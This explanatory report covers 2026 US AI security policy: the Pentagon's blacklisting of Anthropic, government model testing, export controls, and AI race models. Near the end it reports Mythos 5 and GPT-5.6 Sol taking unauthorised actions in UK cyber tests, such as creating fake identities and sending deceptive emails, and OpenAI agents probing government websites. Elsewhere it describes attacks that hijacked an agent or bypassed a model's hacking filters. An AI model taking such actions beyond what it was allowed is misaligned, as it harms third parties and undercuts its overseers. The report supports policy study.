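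In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that training restrictions into Claude counted as "manipulating" it under § 4713. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble. They were more concerned about what Katsas called the "deeply sobering prospect" of a constrained model shutting down mid-operation (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Military Times, 2026).

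The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same incidents. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had treated one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem that Anthropic promptly helped fix. The majority also said that a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. In Lin's account, one executive asked a question, Anthropic took no action afterward, and Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection.

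Lin's account is more detailed and, on these incidents, more convincing. But the D.C. Circuit asked whether Hegseth could reasonably fear that Anthropic might interfere with the Pentagon's work, and judges seldom overrule a defence secretary on that kind of question. The court did not have to decide whether Anthropic really would interfere. According to an essay in Just Security, courts have good reason to defer to a military judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but less reason if the government is using a security label to punish a company for public advocacy.

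The rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes and different government actions. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to Huamani. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it in work for other customers.

The two courts' views of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, so it would be odd if only one of them was a punishment for speech. Lin also saw no emergency that could excuse the lack of advance notice. The D.C. majority did, citing the war with Iran that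 began within days of the dispute, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition, but that was the majority's position, so its summary is probably missing a "not".

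Her reading seems closer to what Congress meant. "Manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and readers usually take the last item to resemble the others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words describe different threats. The majority's best answer is that Congress used "any person" and "manipulate" in § 4713 where § 3252 has "an adversary" and "subvert", and courts normally assume that such differences are deliberate.

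On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Full courts rarely grant these petitions, although the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the importance of the issue improve the odds. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

### What the refusal cost

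Accounts differ on which contracts Anthropic has lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company soon after the designation. However, the government's lawyers told Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and argued that the company had therefore suffered little. In either case, the Pentagon's direct payments were a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue.

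The effect on other customers was potentially much larger. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if the government's measures took full effect.

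The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the designation as an active compliance requirement. Some may have to find and report every use of Claude in their Pentagon work, including inside other companies' software. A company that finds this too troublesome may stop using Claude.

But Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Harris and Cho report a surge in public adoption of Claude, and the company's revenue run rate more than tripled between February and May. It also drew support from people who rarely agree. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs on Anthropic's side and one on the government's. Anthropic's supporters included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties organisations and Catholic theologians. In October the General Services Administration, which had cut off Claude on the day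 of Trump's order, signed a new discount agreement with the company. The valuation expected before Anthropic's November share listing suggests that investors were not deterred either.

This doesn't show that refusing did the company little harm. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, so Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and Trump's order to the agencies were in force for less than a month. Because that period was so short, she gave little weight to the company's later growth. Stronger models probably explain more of that growth than publicity does. Nobody knows how the company would have fared if the court had refused to intervene and Amazon and Google had taken Hegseth's ban literally.

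Parts of the armed forces kept using Claude throughout this period. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, US Central Command reportedly used its models in the bombing of Iran, and the National Security Agency began using Mythos in the spring. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the government could hardly regard it as an urgent danger while relying on it, but the majority was unpersuaded. Armies sometimes have to depend on equipment they distrust until a replacement arrives. Still, Michael wrote in his memo that the operation the Anthropic executive had asked about was "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, and the public record contains no military operation that either of Anthropic's two limits prevented.

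### How other developers might read the case

Anthropic was unusually well placed to refuse. It hardly depended on government sales, its models were among the best available, and it could pay for two lawsuits at once. It had also said publicly for years that it cared more about safety than its competitors did, so accepting the terms would have damaged its reputation with employees and customers. SpaceX, which depends on the government for much of its rocket business, could not take the same risk over Grok. A small company that sells mainly to the Pentagon might not have survived until the injunction.

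It is difficult to tell whether the punishment changed any other developer's decision. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI had been considering them for months before it signed. Google signed in April, but it had been moving towards military work since at least 2022. All three might have done the same if Hegseth had let Anthropic's contract expire instead of punishing the company. The best evidence that the punishment frightened other companies comes from trade associations representing government contractors, which told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. The associations had an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers, but their members also had reason to avoid criticising the Pentagon in court, because they depend on government contracts.

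The rulings have different implications for a cautious developer. If Lin is right that the government was punishing public criticism, a company might avoid retaliation by refusing quietly. Google did something like this in February 2026, when it withdrew from a drone contest and cited a lack of resources, and the Pentagon does not seem to have retaliated. But Google was only giving up a chance at new work, while Anthropic wanted to keep conditions on a model already in use. If the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal itself prompted the government's response, staying quiet would not have helped Anthropic.

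The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" also makes trained safeguards a legal risk for their developers. Every developer trains its models to decline some requests, and OpenAI claims full discretion over the filters around the models it supplies to the Pentagon. Under the majority's reasoning, Hegseth could probably designate OpenAI too if one of those filters blocked work he considered necessary. He has had no reason to, because OpenAI accepted his terms. But a developer deciding how firmly to train a refusal into a military model now has to consider that the Pentagon could later cite that refusal as grounds for excluding the developer.

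## Which safety measures have security agencies pushed developers to adopt?

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026 because the company restricted what its models would do for the armed forces. In June the Commerce Department acted against the same company, apparently because it thought Anthropic's restrictions on other users were too easy to get round. The two actions are consistent if the US government wants to have dangerous capabilities itself and keep them from outsiders. Security agencies generally favour measures that keep such capabilities from outsiders, such as capability tests, well-guarded model weights, limited releases and reports of misuse. But developers and civilian departments began several of these measures, and few are binding.

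### Tests before release

The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is civilian. It belongs to the Commerce Department and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Developers let it test models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so testers can see what the model itself can do. In spring 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, and that its agreements also allowed classified testing. The tests cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

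Some of these tests have led developers to fix flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the UK's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Both bodies found problems that OpenAI had missed, though the company had reason to publicise cases that ended well.

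The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The government said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute had already been testing chemical, biological and cyber capabilities from the start, and it continued to study whether people can keep control of AI systems. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million project to fund alignment research. The institute is part of the UK's science department, but intelligence agencies benefit from its access to models. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Anthropic's Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

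In the United States, Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA itself a leading role. The NSA is the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, and it also helps protect military networks. The order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also deals with the defence of government networks and the prosecution of criminals who hack with AI. Its section on frontier models calls for two things:

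- **A classified benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, must develop secret tests of how well models can hack. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models".
- **A voluntary framework.** Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

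An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day window, and shortening it helped persuade Trump to sign, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. The benchmark covers only hacking, so biological and chemical testing still depends on CAISI's separate agreements.

The relevant section of the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. A developer can therefore decline to hand over a model, though the model can still be labelled without the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in Breaking Defense that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label has few direct consequences under the order, but the order preserves all of agencies' existing powers, including export controls. The Commerce Department used export controls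 against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by their August deadline. They have not published it, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collected accounts of its contents from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees' access would be limited. If that limit applies to the developer's own staff, it would be a significant safety measure, because companies often use their most capable models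 internally for weeks before anyone outside tests them.

The framework is meant to keep hacking tools from adversaries, yet it strangely leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Testing before release matters more for these models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model found to be dangerous but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Commercial policy seems to have outweighed security in this decision. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the White House told developers about the exclusion on the same day that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice.

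It is not clear whether any of the new tests have taken place, or what they found. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". However, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that any company had begun supplying models through the programme.

### A filter for nuclear questions

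Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, produced a more specific safeguard. They began testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024. Anthropic's staff did not know which questions would reveal a serious attempt to build a weapon. The NNSA did know, but could not give them classified details.

The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The classifier had to distinguish someone designing a bomb from a student asking about reactors or a patient asking about radiation treatment. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in preliminary tests on artificial conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries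 and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real traffic, however, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second stage, which analyzed groups of conversations together, helped identify these as harmless.

No law required any of this, and the classifier protects only the models of companies that choose to use it. Anthropic offered to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued in *Wired* that a model's failure to give dangerous answers may only mean that its training data contained no sensitive nuclear material. She is right that the classifier's detection rate does not measure how much danger it prevented. Building a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. But the project did show that an agency can turn secret knowledge into a working filter without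 disclosing it. This method would be more valuable in biology, where the materials are easier to get.

### Guarding the weights

Security agencies have an interest in stopping the theft of model weights, but they have mostly offered advice. In April 2024 the NSA, CISA and agencies from four allied countries published guidance on deploying AI systems securely, which recommended keeping weights in isolated storage and tightly restricting access. NSPM-11, Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that this work could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. Neither the guidance nor the memorandum requires developers to meet a particular standard.

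In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a binding regulation that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models and set security conditions for some foreign data centres. In May, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would stifle innovation and damage relations with friendly countries.

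Developers may need the agencies' help more than their orders. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that companies could not yet defend their weights against the most capable states, and would probably need help from the national security community to do so. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 under its own safety framework, and said the measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Agencies and developers publish little about how well the weights are protected, so it is hard to tell whether the advice has worked. The Congressional Research Service also points out that government testing creates a new target by concentrating sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems.

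### Mythos and the June controls

Anthropic itself chose to restrict access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it named only 12 of the 40 or 50 organisations that received the model. Security agencies were among the first users. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and CAISI had access by late April but CISA did not. Defense One, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the NSA used Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

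Anthropic then wanted to give roughly 70 more companies access to the model, and the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story, reported that the objections concerned security and computing power. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that compute "is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The computing objection is hard to explain as a way of reducing risk, because a shortage of processors doesn't make a model more dangerous, but it could slow service for existing users, including the government. The security objection is easier to defend, because each additional company is another place where someone might misuse the model or gain unauthorised access to it.

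On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations with fewer safeguards, and Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked most hacking requests. On June 12 the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

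The concern turned out to involve a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is correct, barring foreigners from using Fable 5 denied them very little. Anthropic had strong reason to play down the problem, but the government has not published evidence contradicting its account.

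The directive led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also makes Fable 5 wrongly block more ordinary programming requests. Since Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, the gain in safety was probably small.

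The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. OpenAI was under no such directive, but at the government's request it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners before a public release in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

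In April the government was probably trying both to reduce risk and to secure access for itself, since officials raised a security concern and a computing concern together. The June controls look more like a hurried attempt to reduce risk. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the dispute, which is an odd result if the aim was to secure access for the intelligence agencies, although officials may not have expected Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. That comparison fits either motive, because governments want to own nuclear weapons and to keep them from others.

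The government ended up with better access, whatever officials intended in June. Anthropic promised expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the controls cannot explain all of it. But Anthropic made these promises just after the government stopped blocking its best product, which competitors would have noticed when considering whether to join a "voluntary" programme.

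### Reporting to the government

Developers often know about misuse before anyone else. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company had banned the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities. The case shows why security agencies would want such reports, though no federal rule required this one.

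Since the June dispute, Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and to share its reports on hackers before publishing them. It will also join the voluntary clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 creates to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the department did not specifically request money for it in its 2027 budget.

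President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report on their training, safety tests and protection of model weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The strongest reporting duty now comes from California, where a 2025 law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

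### What secrecy protects and hides

There are good reasons to classify some tests. A realistic set of questions about weapons design could help somebody design a weapon. Testers with clearances know what has proved difficult in real weapons programmes, whereas outside researchers have to guess and may spend their time on information already in textbooks. Publishing a hacking benchmark would also let developers train their models to do well, or badly, on those questions.

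But secrecy now covers much more than the questions. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework, which left researchers, allied governments and uninvited developers to guess at its rules. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) noted that spy agencies and the Commerce Department had already been disagreeing over who should test models.

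Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports a role for the NSA, objected to the reported instruction. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that published results help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In one from September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A business choosing between models could not have used this result if it had been classified.

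The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It decides which models are dangerously good at hacking, and it wants to use capable models against foreign networks, so it might prefer a quiet arrangement with a developer to a public warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch its errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models instead. These centres already hold clearances and take no money from developers. However, their sponsor would often be the Pentagon, so they would be less independent of the government than of the companies.

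Other critics want the rules made public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports allegations that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption, though these concern what secrecy makes possible and are not evidence of wrongdoing. Semafor compared the arrangement unfavourably with drug approval and car safety tests, but suggested that the government may not yet have much of a method to disclose.

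The UK institute shows that a government can test for security risks and still publish uncomfortable results. In August 2026 it disclosed that during its cyber tests, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute acknowledged that it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Its disclosure meant other testers could learn from that mistake.

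### Audits and the White House accord

Independent audits are the main evidence against the idea that security agencies drive safety policy. An auditor checks whether a developer keeps its promises, such as running the tests in its safety framework or delaying a launch when the results are bad. Audits directly restrain the developer but do little to keep capabilities from outsiders. Most of the pressure for them has come from legislators and outside experts.

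In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. In 2026, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden, called on Congress to make third-party audits mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Buchanan also advises Anthropic. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to lead federal oversight so that oversight is not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

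On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dismissed a critical auditor would face bad publicity and perhaps anger from the president. SB 1047 could have allowed California's attorney general to sue such a company.

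## Does rivalry between states make developers and governments less willing to accept limits?

Fear of foreign rivals seems to make governments less willing to limit AI. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors at six companies but not for a slowdown. On the day President Trump signed it, he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The evidence suggests that competition with other companies influences developers more, although Google and Meta both cited global competition when they loosened their rules on military use.

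### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. One government fears an attack and buys weapons to defend itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it buys some too, which the first government takes as proof that it was right to worry. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

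It is very hard to tell offensive AI from defensive AI because, as the National Security Agency's reported uses of Mythos show, an agency can use the same model to look for weaknesses in its own country's networks and in a rival's. A Chinese official who learned that the agency had Mythos would have to assume it was being used against China. Even safety measures can look hostile. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public was careful by American standards, but to Beijing it meant that a US spy agency had a hacking tool that Chinese defenders could not study. US officials describe limits on chip exports as a precaution against Chinese military AI, while Chinese officials describe them as an attempt to hold their country back.

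How much a state fears holding back depends on what it would lose if its rival pressed ahead. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to describe this relationship more precisely.

### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

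A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. If it chooses precautions *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own precautions to just under *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by cutting precautions as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or total safety if its lead is at least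 as large as *e*.

| Lead (Δ) | Risk of disaster if *e* = 1 | Risk of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

A team with a small lead over a bitter enemy can take only a tenth of the precautions it would like. It can take most of them if its lead is large, and no team takes any if the teams are exactly level.

In this model, more information can also raise the risk of disaster. If two bitterly hostile teams each have a capability somewhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give an average disaster risk of 50 percent when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk rises to 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions almost to nothing. States spy on each other constantly, which could therefore make a race between them more dangerous. But if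 a small lead does little to decide the winner, disclosure can reduce the risk, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes that the first AI ends the contest permanently, that teams cannot negotiate, and that every precaution slows a team down. The last assumption is often wrong, since training an AI system to be reliable also makes it more useful. The model fits best when a safety measure does little except cause delay, as a pause in training does.

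### When the laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that hurts both.

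If two states are very hostile and the trailing state is close enough to have a real chance of winning, it deploys technology it does not yet understand. If it catches up, it becomes more cautious because it can compete without taking such a large risk. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is too weak to win by taking that risk, it waits, and a wide gap is safer. A US lead over China could therefore make either country more or less careful, depending on how desperate the Chinese government feels.

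Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, the laggard holds back when a rushed deployment has about an 18 percent chance of causing disaster. If researchers cut that chance to 16 percent, both states rush, and the overall risk rises. In both this model and the one by Armstrong and colleagues, however, greater enmity never makes a race safer. That is probably the most useful result for diplomats, who can't do much about how capability and risk are related.

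*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the belief that AI might kill everyone would not make a government slow down if a rival were about to deploy anyway. The state would suffer the same catastrophe whether it waited or not, so the size of the catastrophe would not affect its decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that pauses alone becomes less secure relative to its opponent.

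In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They modelled two states that each choose between pausing and racing, and assumed that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both governments think the harm from losing control of AI would far exceed the gains from winning, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they are somewhat less worried, both would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. If they are less worried still and neither is far ahead, both race. In some other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

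The disagreement seems to depend on whether one state's restraint makes disaster less likely. It does if each additional competitor adds to the danger, but not if the rival will take the same risk regardless. Mathematical modelling alone cannot settle which is true. The paper by Roussel and colleagues is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence for now. But Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the room for a pause currently looks limited, which does not help the institute's case.

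### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's revision of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a real decision to compare with these models. The original 2023 version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Earlier versions had already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company.

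Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue that they were clearly safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level in the United States.
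- **Cost.** One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements, such as protecting its weights from the most capable states.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds an argument from the theory of competitive races. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The policy concedes that this had not yet happened. Anthropic was changing its rules in anticipation of a problem, and the change also suited its business.

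The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have strong safeguards, in which case it will wait until it matches them. The policy is fairly close to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a large lead takes every precaution. Anthropic no longer promises to wait when its lead is small, though it does not plan to discard its safeguards. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Since the company itself judges whether it is ahead, and clear evidence about competitors' secret projects is hard to get, the two commitments may never apply.

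The rivals in this policy are other AI developers. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Competition between states may have contributed indirectly by making the US government less interested in regulation that would have bound all developers.

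There is little evidence that military pressure led to the new policy, though some people suspected a connection because it took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum about "all lawful uses". The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two use limits, which were in a different policy, and Amodei publicly refused two days later. Even if the new policy was a concession, it gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technologies, said the change reflected confidence in the company's product and not military pressure, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Anthropic gave a different explanation, which also did not involve the armed forces.

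### Calls to slow down, and the official reply

Seven months later, Amodei called for slower AI development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026. It proposed outside evaluators working inside each developer, coordination within the industry on pace, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the evaluators. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

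Competitors who want to slow down together but fear doing so alone would behave much like this. The company heads quickly agreed to the evaluators, who did little to slow them down, and left the pace of development to be negotiated. A sceptic could also argue that a slowdown benefits whoever is ahead, and that these company heads had a lot to protect.

But some developers had already stopped parts of their work without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI wrote in "Path to Astra" that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause after its agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

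These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company can stop while its competitors continue, though they were short and most followed embarrassing failures. In the race models, a disaster hurts everyone equally, so a team gains little by being the only careful one. But a developer whose agents break into another company's network faces investigators and angry customers, whatever its competitors are doing. Harm to the developer itself may restrain it more than fear of a shared catastrophe does.

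The White House refused to slow AI development. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The day after the summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

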